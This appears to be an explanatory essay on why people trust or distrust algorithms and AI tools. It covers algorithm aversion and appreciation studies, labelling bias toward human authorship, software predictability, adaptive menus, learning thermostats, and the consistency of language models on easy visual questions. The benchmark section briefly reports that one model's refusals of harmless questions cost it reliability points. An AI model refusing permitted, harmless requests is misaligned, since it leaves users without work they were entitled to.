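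One likely reason people reject a machine's judgment is that they expect too much of it. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. People who had seen the model's results lowered their estimate for it to 15, and people who had seen their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, which was a drop of 15 states for the model and 9 for the participants. Psychologists call the belief that machines should be flawless the perfect automation schema. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people who hold this belief take any error as a sign that the system is fundamentally inadequate, but more readily blame a person's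 error on the situation.

But disappointed expectations can't be the whole explanation, because participants in every group still thought the model more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. Another reason may be that people doubt machines can learn. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently, but rated people better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a machine always works the same way, it will presumably repeat its mistake, while a person may do better next time. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists both inflated expectations and doubts about learning as possible reasons people use algorithms less after an error.

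In these experiments, the belief that people would learn from practice was misplaced. Everyone in Study 2 practised on 15 students and got feedback, but their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 when money was at stake.

Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people also like how much human forecasts vary. They accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast in return for a higher chance of a very good one, especially when the outcome is uncertain. On this account, they don't object to algorithms themselves.

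A sharp loss of trust can be sensible when someone knows little about the machine. Suppose Marta, the invented bookkeeper, tries a new invoice reader that she thinks is equally likely to be good, misreading 2 percent of invoices, or bad, misreading 20 percent. If it misreads the first invoice, the probability that it is bad rises from 50 to about 91 percent, because a bad reader is ten times as likely to make that mistake. The same mistake by a colleague of ten years would barely change her opinion of that colleague. She would therefore lose far more trust in the machine, even with no prejudice against machines. This doesn't justify the choice of people who bet on themselves after watching the model beat them over 15 rounds.

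People don't always lose more trust in a machine than in a human after bad advice. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who do paid tasks online received investment advice from either a human expert or an algorithm. The initial adoption rate was 56 percent for the human's advice and 57.7 percent for the algorithm's. When the advice failed on the seventh day, adoption fell back to about its starting level in both cases. The researchers warned that these workers may be more comfortable with technology than the general public.

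### Weight of advice and algorithm appreciation

Choosing between a person and a machine is all or nothing, but people often take some account of advice without following it completely. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 140, and settles on 120. She has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the advice, so its weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

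Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to compare identical advice with different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after seeing an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some were told the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. The advice had a weight of 0.45 when people thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone whose first guess was 140 pounds would move to about 150 in the first case and 147 in the second. Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation.

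People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's when they predicted how high songs would rank in the charts and how attractive one stranger would find another. When 119 researchers predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment, they expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight on average, but people gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they underused the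 algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

#### Reconciling the two papers

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they point out that such participants in the earlier studies also preferred the model or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after people saw the model make mistakes. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any past performance, 66 percent of people bet on the model over their own forecast, and 88 percent bet on it over another participant's.

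The 22-point difference between those figures shows how much people favour their own judgment. Someone who rejects a machine's advice may be overconfident, and might have rejected a colleague's advice too. To find out whether people object to the machine itself, researchers have to compare its advice with another adviser's as well as with the person's own opinion.

Expertise also makes people less open to advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to other people's, and those who received the algorithm's advice made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

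### Tasks that people want a person to do

People's willingness to rely on a machine also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued that people are more averse to algorithms when a task seems subjective. According to a summary of their results in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), people's belief that an algorithm works well affected their willingness to rely on it more than their discomfort with it did. This resembles the older finding that usefulness predicts the use of office software better than liking does.

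A task's subjectivity doesn't fully explain why people reject a machine's judgment, since Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person even when predicting romantic attraction. In medicine, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that patients worry a machine will treat them as an average case and overlook what is unusual about them. One remedy is to present the algorithm as taking a patient's individual characteristics into account.

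Practical benefits can matter more to people than accuracy or whether a human or a machine decides. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article about consumer choices, reports that people often preferred to have an algorithm make a decision, especially when it offered them some benefit over a human. Their preferences depended more on relative costs and benefits than on relative accuracy, and they tended to stay with the default decision-maker. Schaap and colleagues similarly concluded in 2024 that people accept or reject automated decisions based on the benefits and how much control people keep.

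#### Capability and personalisation

Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile these findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their theory is that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task needs to be tailored to the individual. Coders rated each situation on both points. Predicting sales, one of MIT Sloan's examples, needs little tailoring. Co-author Jackson Lu said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation.

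The results fit the theory. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary. Elsewhere, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random person rating an AI would give a higher rating than a random person rating a human about 58 percent of the time where both conditions held, and about 36 percent of the time elsewhere.

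The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further, after removing eight extreme ones. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personalisation needed? | Number of results | Average preference | Range expected in 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | +0.27 | −0.14 to +0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
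| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to +0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to +0.17 |

Unsurprisingly, people prefer AI when it seems better at the job. The second row is more informative, because it shows people preferring a human even though AI seemed more capable. But that row has the fewest results. The ranges in the last column are also wide, so the theory predicts the average result better than it predicts the result of any particular study.

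Qin and colleagues also tested whether how analytical or emotional a task was explained the preference for AI. Neither measure helped explain it, whether they combined the two or paired one of them with capability or personalisation. This counts against the idea that people want machines for analytical tasks and humans for emotional ones.

People's preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so what they say about an AI adviser may overstate how readily they'll use one. The meta-analysis covers articles from 2000 to 2022, so it provides little evidence about current chatbots. If people now think AI is more capable at a task than they did then, the theory predicts that their preference could reverse, unless they want personal treatment.

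Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined the evidence differently, analysing 440 results from 76,142 people, and found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argued that consumers' resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Only about a quarter of the results in the table come from situations that favour AI, so including more sales forecasts and fewer medical decisions would make the average more favourable to AI.

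### Letting people adjust the answer

People who distrust an imperfect model may still use it if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were more willing to rely on a model's forecasts when they could modify them, even slightly. The size of the permitted change made little difference. In an earlier draft, they also reported that people who could make changes were more satisfied with the process and more tolerant of the model's errors.

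Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test and added another possible remedy, showing people how the model works. They recruited 300 people online to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, and analysed results from 280 after excluding the rest because of attention checks. Participants saw the temperature, the time of day and four other facts, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. They could get help from a model trained on real rentals. The researchers told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average; typical demand was 190.

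One group could either use the model's predictions unchanged or do without them. Another could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles or do without the model. A third saw every prediction and could change it freely. About half of each group also saw charts of how each fact affected the model's predictions.

Seventy-four percent of people who could make limited changes to the model chose it, compared with 51 percent of those who couldn't change it. The charts had little effect. Sixty-four percent of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

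People with more freedom also made better predictions. The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that couldn't make changes, 110 in the group that could make limited ones and 100 in the group with complete freedom. Most of the benefit came from getting people to use the model at all. In the group that couldn't make changes, if the model was off by its usual 80 bicycles for those who accepted it, those who refused it must have been off by nearly 180. Changes usually made the model's predictions worse, but 68 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions.

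This experiment doesn't prove that explanations are useless, because Bohlen and colleagues showed participants the charts only once, before telling them that they would have to choose, and didn't check whether anyone had studied them. They calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. The limit of 50 bicycles was also generous compared with average demand of 190, so the result is stronger evidence for giving people a fair amount of control than for giving them a token amount.

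Many everyday AI tools allow this kind of control. Marta can rewrite any sentence in a letter her chatbot drafts. She has much less chance to correct an order that an AI agent has already placed.

### Identical writing with different labels

Studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, show that people may judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose which better matched the named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

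| What readers saw | How often they chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% |

Readers slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know who had written them. Correct labels removed this preference, and reversed labels strengthened it. Preference for GPT-4's versions differed by 13.7 percentage points between the two kinds of labels, even though the passages were the same.

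One label named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4 as the source of the text, so some readers may have deferred to Queneau as a published author. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral labels and found the same bias, but only when language models were the judges. The 13 models they tested were more biased towards human authorship than people were, with a difference of 34.3 points.

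Haverals and Martin's 2025 experiment used GPT-4, which newer models had already surpassed. People might choose a better model's writing more often under any label, but the label could still affect their choices. In earlier experiments they review, people rated news articles as less trustworthy and music as less moving when they believed a machine had produced them. These ratings don't show whether labels also change what people buy.

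This bias towards human work differs from the aversion that follows a mistake. Readers had no record of GPT-4's errors, and they could judge the passage directly. The label still changed their answer to a question about style, where the author's identity should not have mattered.

In other cases, who wrote something is part of its value. A widow might see that a chatbot's condolence letter is better written than her friend's and still prefer the friend's, because she wants to know that her friend thought about her.

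### When preferring a person is a mistake

Researchers use the word "aversion" for several kinds of behaviour, although it suggests an irrational dislike. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some researchers reserve it for rejecting an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others apply it to any disapproval of an algorithm. *Feeling or thinking?*, which is about customer service in online education, separates "user aversion", an unfavourable response to dealing with an AI system, from reluctance to rely on its advice. For example, a customer may hate talking to a chatbot but still believe its answer about her refund.

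Some measures also make people look more unreasonable than they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted every failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as algorithm aversion. By that measure, the rate was 45.1 percent among the general public and 44.4 percent in a sample from West Point, the American military academy. But people have to decide whether to follow advice before they know if it is correct. Some who rejected it may also have been sceptical of advice in general, as most people in advice experiments are.

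Preferring a person is clearly a mistake when someone wants only the most accurate answer, has good evidence that the machine is more accurate at this task, and knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen the model outperform them came close to meeting these conditions. They had the same facts as the model, and their pay depended on accuracy. But in the first study, betting on themselves cost people an average of only 40 cents, which some may have considered a fair price for the enjoyment of playing.

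#### Unknown accuracy

Ordinary users seldom have evidence that good. Nobody shows Marta 15 of her chatbot's answers next to the correct ones. She may notice only the errors that cause trouble, and she can infer little about its tax answers from the letters it writes. If she asks an accountant about tax instead, she may be giving up a better answer, but she isn't ignoring proof that the chatbot is better. If a company published its tool's error rate on everyday tasks, and the rate was low, people like her would have more reason to trust the tool.

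#### Unusual cases

A person may also have information that the machine lacks. If one of Marta's suppliers has phoned to say its bank details have changed, she is right to override an invoice reader that fills in the old ones. This is also the best reason for patients to want a doctor to consider their individual circumstances.

But people can be too quick to see a case as an exception. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. To justify overriding a good model, a person needs a specific fact that the model lacks and some reason to think it changes the answer, not just a feeling that the case is special. Similarly, a patient's preference for a doctor makes sense only if the doctor notices what the machine would miss.

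#### Accountability

People want more than accuracy from a decision. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan may want a person to explain why, listen to an objection and take responsibility if the decision was wrong. People are particularly likely to prefer a human for moral decisions because they think machines lack a mind and emotions, according to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*. An applicant could reasonably prefer a loan officer who can reconsider to a slightly more accurate model whose decisions are final. The officer loses this advantage if they can only read out the model's decision.

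Responsibility can also make people cautious about tools they use themselves. If Marta's employer would blame her for a wrong payment, she has good reason to check the invoice reader's work even if it makes fewer mistakes than she does. The experiments leave out this kind of blame, since a participant who picked the wrong forecaster lost only part of a bonus.

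## Why users ask for simple, predictable software

Marta, the invented bookkeeper, checks what her invoice reader has entered because her employer would blame her for a wrong payment. She could check far fewer invoices if she knew which ones it tends to misread. That knowledge is part of predictability, which is how well a user can foresee what software will do next. People complained about unpredictable software long before AI tools existed, and researchers have measured some of the problems it causes.

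### Predictability and four related qualities

Someone who asks for predictable software may want fewer mistakes, or a way to undo them. The table lists five qualities that are easy to mix up because well-made software often has all of them. Each invented example in the table has only one of them.

| Quality | Meaning | Example with only this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The user can foresee what the software will do next | A payroll program with hundreds of menus always rounds overtime down to the full hour. It gives no reason, and nobody can override it. |
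| Accuracy | The results are usually right | A bank's fraud filter stops almost nothing but fraud. Customers can't foresee what it will stop, learn why or release a payment, and its security screens are a maze. |
| Simplicity | There is little to learn or choose | A photo app has one button, marked "improve". It alters each picture differently, often for the worse, with no explanation and no undo. |
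| Transparency | The user can see how the software reaches its results | A town publishes the 90 pages of rules and the random numbers behind its parking permits. Residents can't foresee or change the outcome, and many permits go to people without cars. |
| User control | The user can start, change, stop or undo what the software does | An image editor has 200 sliders and can undo any of them. Their effects are hard to foresee or explain, and most make the picture worse. |

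A tool that never errs is also predictable, provided the user knows what a right answer looks like. Once tools make mistakes, the more accurate one may be less predictable. If an invoice reader misreads 2 percent of invoices at random, the user has to check them all or accept some wrong payments. If another reader misreads every handwritten invoice and no others, the user can type those in and leave the rest alone. Even if handwritten invoices are 5 percent of the total, the less accurate reader may save more work.

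### Norman's gulfs and least astonishment

In the 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman described two gaps that people have to cross when they use a machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to do and the actions the machine offers. An office worker faces it when she can't find the setting for double-sided printing. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine has done and what the person can tell about it. She faces this one when she presses "print", nothing comes out, and she can't tell whether the printer is busy or broken.

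Chatbots narrow the gulf of execution, since people can ask for what they want in ordinary words. But they can leave the gulf of evaluation very wide. A wrong answer about tax is written as fluently as a right one, and the people who ask may not know enough to tell them apart.

Programmers and interface designers have an old rule for avoiding some of these problems, the principle of least astonishment. When software could reasonably behave in several ways, it should do what will surprise its users least. The rule favours convention, because people's expectations come from the software they already know. Those expectations also give users a reason to dislike improvements, since moving a button to a better place surprises everyone who had learned the old one.

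### Time lost to frustration

In the best-known attempt to measure what goes wrong for users, participants lost about half of their time at the computer to fixing problems and recovering lost work. For *Determining Causes and Severity of End-User Frustration*, Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues (2004) had 59 computing students do their normal tasks for at least an hour and fill in a form whenever something frustrated them. The students also sat beside another 52 people and recorded what frustrated them. The average share of time lost was 50.1 percent for people who reported on themselves and 49.9 percent for those whom a student observed.

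The figure is probably too high. One participant claimed 600 lost minutes for a dropped chat connection that had lasted 20. Without the five people who reported the largest losses, the averages fall to about 39 and 42 percent. If we count only the time people spent fixing problems, they fall below 30 percent. Ceaparu and colleagues had also told participants to report at least three frustrating experiences, which may have encouraged some to look for trouble or keep going until they found it.

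That instruction can't be the whole explanation. Lazar and colleagues later repeated the exercise, apparently without the minimum, with 50 professionals, who still lost 44 percent of their time. In *Frustration*, Hertzum (2010) found a smaller loss among 21 students, who spent 16 percent of their time trying to fix problems and another 11 percent recovering lost work.

The largest repetition came much later, in *Frustration* (Hertzum and Hornbæk, 2023), which analysed reports from 234 people recruited online in 2021, each covering one hour of ordinary computer use. Participants did not have to report any frustrations, and 37 percent reported none. On average, people lost between 11 and 20 percent of the hour, depending on how the researchers treated 33 reports claiming that a single problem had taken more than the whole hour. Some participants had struggled with the form's time field, so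 the researchers calculated the average once after removing the hours entered in those reports and once after capping each loss at 60 minutes.

Software probably improved between the two studies, but we can't tell by how much because the participants differed. Those in the first study were mostly students and people the students knew, while those in the second were paid volunteers with a median of six to eight hours of computer use a day. The frequency of problems also fell less than the time lost. Dividing the totals gives about 1.3 frustrating experiences an hour in the first study and 0.8 in the second. The problems in the second study were nearly as upsetting as those in the first, with a median rating of 7 on a scale from 1 to 9.

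#### The causes

Much of people's frustration came from software that failed, and little came from clever software behaving oddly. Hertzum and Hornbæk attributed 49 percent of incidents to poor performance, mainly computers that were slow, froze or crashed. Another 36 percent came from poor usability, such as pop-ups and features that were hard to find, and 16 percent from software that didn't do what the person needed. In the earlier study, the most common specific causes were error messages, dropped connections, freezes, slow downloads, and features that were missing or hard to find.

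Only a few incidents broke the principle of least astonishment in the narrow sense. Ceaparu and colleagues counted 23 cases in which the computer's response didn't match the user's action and 12 unexpected message boxes, together about 9 percent of the total. Some of the later participants had similar complaints, such as autocorrect changing words in an email that the writer wanted left alone.

Before their hour began, Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants also described what generally frustrated them about computers. Thirty-eight percent of the descriptions were about slow or unresponsive systems, 5 percent were about unexpected automatic updates, and 4 percent were about systems that were difficult to understand or use. So when people say they want software that "just works", many of them probably mean that they want it to respond quickly and reliably.

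Most of the problems weren't new to the people who had them. About 74 percent of the incidents in the first study had happened before. In the second, among the incidents for which people answered the question, 84 percent had happened before, and people thought 87 percent could happen again. They could foresee that a problem would return, but often not when, and knowing was little comfort because they couldn't prevent it. Hertzum and Hornbæk thought that having problems recur without being able to prevent them probably made people more frustrated.

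Experience didn't seem to help much either. People who considered themselves experienced with computers lost as much time as others and were just as frustrated by each incident. Training would do little to reduce ordinary users' complaints about computers that freeze.

### Software that rearranges itself

Some unpredictable behaviour, unlike a crash, is meant to help users. A large program has hundreds of commands, but most people use only a few, and which ones they use varies from person to person. Designers have therefore tried to simplify software by making it move each person's favourite commands to the front. This makes the software less predictable, because the commands no longer stay in the same place.

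Microsoft tried menus that adapted to each user in Office 2000. The menus opened in a short version that showed only some commands, and the rest appeared after a click or a few seconds' wait. When someone chose a command from the long menu, it joined the short one, then disappeared if it went unused for a while. People could turn the feature off or reset it, but they couldn't choose which commands the short menu showed.

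Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), tested a similar idea on 27 students. Each student used three kinds of menu, all with a section at the top for four items. In the static menu, these items never changed. In the adaptive menu, the software kept replacing them based on what the student had used often and recently. In the adaptable menu, the section started empty and the students filled it themselves by clicking small arrows.

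The students made 200 selections with each menu, took a short break, and made the same 200 again. The researchers had taken the sequence from an administrative assistant's real use of Microsoft Word and replaced the command names with other words, such as names of cities and drinks. In the second round, the 200 selections took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The 22 students who customised their menus properly were as fast with the adaptable menu as with the static one, at about 301 seconds.

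Only 4 of the 27 participants preferred the static menu, which suggests that users wanted more than predictability. Fifteen liked the adaptable menu best and 8 liked the adaptive one, although the difference could have been due to chance. Six participants complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent, while others liked its speed at the start, before they had learned where everything was. Most people seem to have wanted a menu they could change themselves. This resembles the finding that people accept an imperfect forecasting model more readily when they can adjust its answers.

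The static menu also had an advantage that real menus lack, because its top four items were the ones students would select most often in the sequence. No designer could know those in advance. In the first round, students hadn't yet been able to customise the adaptable menu, so it worked like an ordinary menu. They took 411 seconds with it and 354 with the adaptive menu. Findlater and McGrenere didn't test this difference, but it suggests that a menu that rearranges itself can be faster than one that nobody has arranged.

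Control also takes users time to set up. Students spent an average of 142 seconds customising. In the second round, those who customised were 26 seconds faster with their own menu than with the adaptive one. The 200 selections represented about four weeks of the assistant's work, so it would take about five months to recover the time spent customising. Four of the five students who didn't customise had used the adaptable menu first, so they hadn't yet seen how useful a well-filled top section could be.

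#### When accuracy matters more than predictability

An adaptive menu can be annoying because its predictions are wrong or because users can't anticipate them. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) separated these two causes. In the study, 23 experienced users of office software saw a picture of a button, then had to find and click that button in a modified version of Word. The button was always in its usual menu, and sometimes a copy was also on an extra toolbar, which held eight buttons and changed as people worked.

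The researchers varied how often the toolbar held the right button (50 or 70 percent of the time) and whether its changes were predictable. In the predictable version, it held the eight buttons the person had used most recently, and most people worked out this rule. In the other version, the changes were random. Everyone tried all four combinations and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Extra toolbar | Time for 50 buttons, after 10 for practice | Used the copy when it was there | "Frustrating" | "In control" |
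|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 69% | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 73% | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 89% | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 84% | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Accuracy made people faster and more willing to use the toolbar, and predictability did neither. In the middle rows, which compare the two directly, people found the random but more accurate toolbar more useful and much less frustrating than the predictable one, and they felt almost as much in control with it. Gajos and colleagues had expected the opposite. The result is striking because random changes are about as unpredictable as software can get, and raising accuracy from 50 to 70 percent still leaves a lot of mistakes.

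Predictability still raised people's sense of control by one point on average, slightly more than accuracy did. Eye-tracking of some participants also suggested that it helped them decide where to look. They searched the toolbar without success 41 percent of the time when it changed at random and 34 percent when it followed the rule.

But a wrong guess in this experiment wasted only a glance, because the original button was still in its place. In the study by Findlater and McGrenere, the adaptive menu moved the items themselves, so people had to search for something they had already learned to find. If a mistake had deleted a file, the participants might have cared much more about being able to predict it. So accuracy can matter more than predictability when people can ignore a wrong guess, but neither experiment shows what happens when they can't.

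### Thermostats and voice assistants

By the early 2010s, people could buy software for their homes that learned from how they used it. The Nest thermostat appeared in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 or $40. It built a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made to the temperature. If its sensor detected no movement for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and stopped keeping it at a comfortable temperature.

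For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a learning thermostat, and ten of the households kept a diary for three weeks. Most people were happy with the thermostat overall. They liked its looks and enjoyed changing the temperature from their phones, but they were less happy with the features that were supposed to be intelligent.

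The thermostat recorded what people did but not why. One man lowered the temperature for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat treated this as his new routine. Six months earlier he had said it worked well, but now he was thinking of removing it and told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it." Another owner called the thermostat "arrogant" because it wouldn't stay at the temperature he had chosen for the evening.

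Both of Norman's gulfs appeared in these homes. Owners could turn the dial but couldn't mark a change as a one-off, a gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation was at least as wide. One owner couldn't tell whether the thermostat had finished learning. Another deleted some settings he didn't want, found that the schedule no longer updated itself, and assumed it was his own fault.

An owner could also lose the benefits of a feature after a single failure. One man was working at home when the house warmed to about 80 degrees Fahrenheit because the thermostat had classed it as empty, so he switched the feature off. He regretted this a week later, when he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he left the feature off because he expected it to fail again. People in the forecasting experiments similarly abandoned a good model after seeing it err, but he had reason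 to doubt that this feature was any good.

Yang and Newman identify nine people who thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought it learned badly. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or liked a constant temperature. Software that learns habits is more predictable for people whose habits are predictable, so the same product can seem sensible in one house and erratic in another. Many of the dissatisfied owners still kept the learning switched on and corrected the schedule by hand.

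These owners were not typical of the public. In 18 of the 19 households, a man was mainly in charge of the thermostat, and many of them worked with software. If they couldn't work out what the thermostat was doing, people with less technical knowledge would probably have struggled too, and might have had less patience with it.

Voice assistants raised expectations even further, since people could speak to them. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) describes a gulf between what 14 interviewed users expected of assistants from companies such as Apple, Amazon and Google and what they experienced. A menu lists what a program can do, but a voice-only assistant offers no such list. Because it answers in a human voice, people may also assume that it understands as much as a human would. Current chatbots are much more capable than the assistants of 2016, so those particular failures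 no longer apply, but a chatbot's empty text box still doesn't show people what it can do.

### Language models

A language model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Most tests report how often models are right on a single try, which hides how much a user can depend on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this reliability directly, using questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

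The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The four questions in a group test the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, without letting them search the web or run code. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

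| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When tries were grouped in sets of 16, the models got every try right in an average of 86 percent of sets. Small gaps between models on single tries became large when all 16 had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on sets of 16. Its refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for about 4 of those points.

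Random variation explains less of this than we might expect. If a model was right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61 percent of groups. The best models did far better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between tries. It would get 97.9 percent of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right all four times.

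The complaint that a chatbot can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time therefore barely applies to that model on questions like these. The harder problem is knowing which questions it will get wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in the group. In most groups where one of the 12 best models failed, it failed on just one question and got the other three right every time. Someone who gets right answers from a chatbot about three similar pictures may still get a wrong one about the fourth.

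People's sense of what is difficult doesn't help them predict what a model can do, either. The types of question that people found hardest tended to be the ones that models did best on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which most people find easy. Users therefore can't assume that a model that solves a hard logic problem can also count the keys on a ring, as they usually would with a colleague.

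The mistakes are hard to spot, too. In about 40 percent of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Expressions of doubt appeared in 14 percent of the wrong answers from Google's models, 7 percent of those from OpenAI's and 39 percent of those from Anthropic's. The researchers didn't count how often correct answers included similar doubts, so we don't know how useful these warnings are.

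The test makes the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and the models were more consistent on text-only questions. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score for a single try, although nobody tested whether the same person would get them right four times in a row. An error rate of 2 or 3 percent on awkward pictures is hardly a concern for Marta's letters to late-paying customers, but it would matter for an AI agent that reads scanned delivery notes all day and orders whatever seems to be missing.

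#### When the provider replaces the model

Users can learn a tool's weaknesses by experience, as long as the tool stays the same. Most chatbots don't, because the provider can replace the underlying model at any time. Kelly and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in the summer of 2026, when the model was new. By the time they ran the final test later that year, Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to its successor, so they had to leave it out of the test.

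A new model is often better than the one it replaces. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 50 percent of groups, and Fable 5.2 did so in 74 percent. But someone who had learned what to avoid with the old model would have to start again with the new one. Reliability can also change without a new model. Several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, lost 18 to 20 points when the researchers reduced how much the models reasoned before answering. Ordinary users may not know that this setting exists or that it has changed.

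The best-known protest against a replacement came in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, the previous default, with almost no notice. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the better model, but many users demanded the old one back. Some had built routines around its way of writing, and others missed it as they would a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

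The protest shows that a gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily make up for losing something familiar. It is weaker evidence that people want predictability in general, because those who missed GPT-4o's warmth might have objected just as much if OpenAI had announced the change a year ahead. The people who care most are also the most likely to protest, so we can't infer from the protest how many ChatGPT users were annoyed by the change, pleased with it or unaware of it.

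### When people accept unpredictable software

People sometimes want results they can't predict. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten bakery names would be disappointed to get only names she had already thought of. Surprise is also much of the appeal of picture generators, playlists and games. People may put up with some very bad results for the chance of a very good one, as Dietvorst and Bharti found for forecasts.

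Users usually want variety in some respects and not in others. Someone who uses a chatbot to remind a customer about a late payment may want the fourth letter to read differently from the first three, but with the same bank account number. Users who ask for more predictable AI may therefore want certain things to stay fixed while the rest varies.

People can also tolerate unpredictable mistakes that are easy to notice and correct. How easy a mistake is to deal with can matter more than how often it happens. This is probably why the random toolbar did so well, and why some Nest owners left the learning on and kept correcting its schedule.

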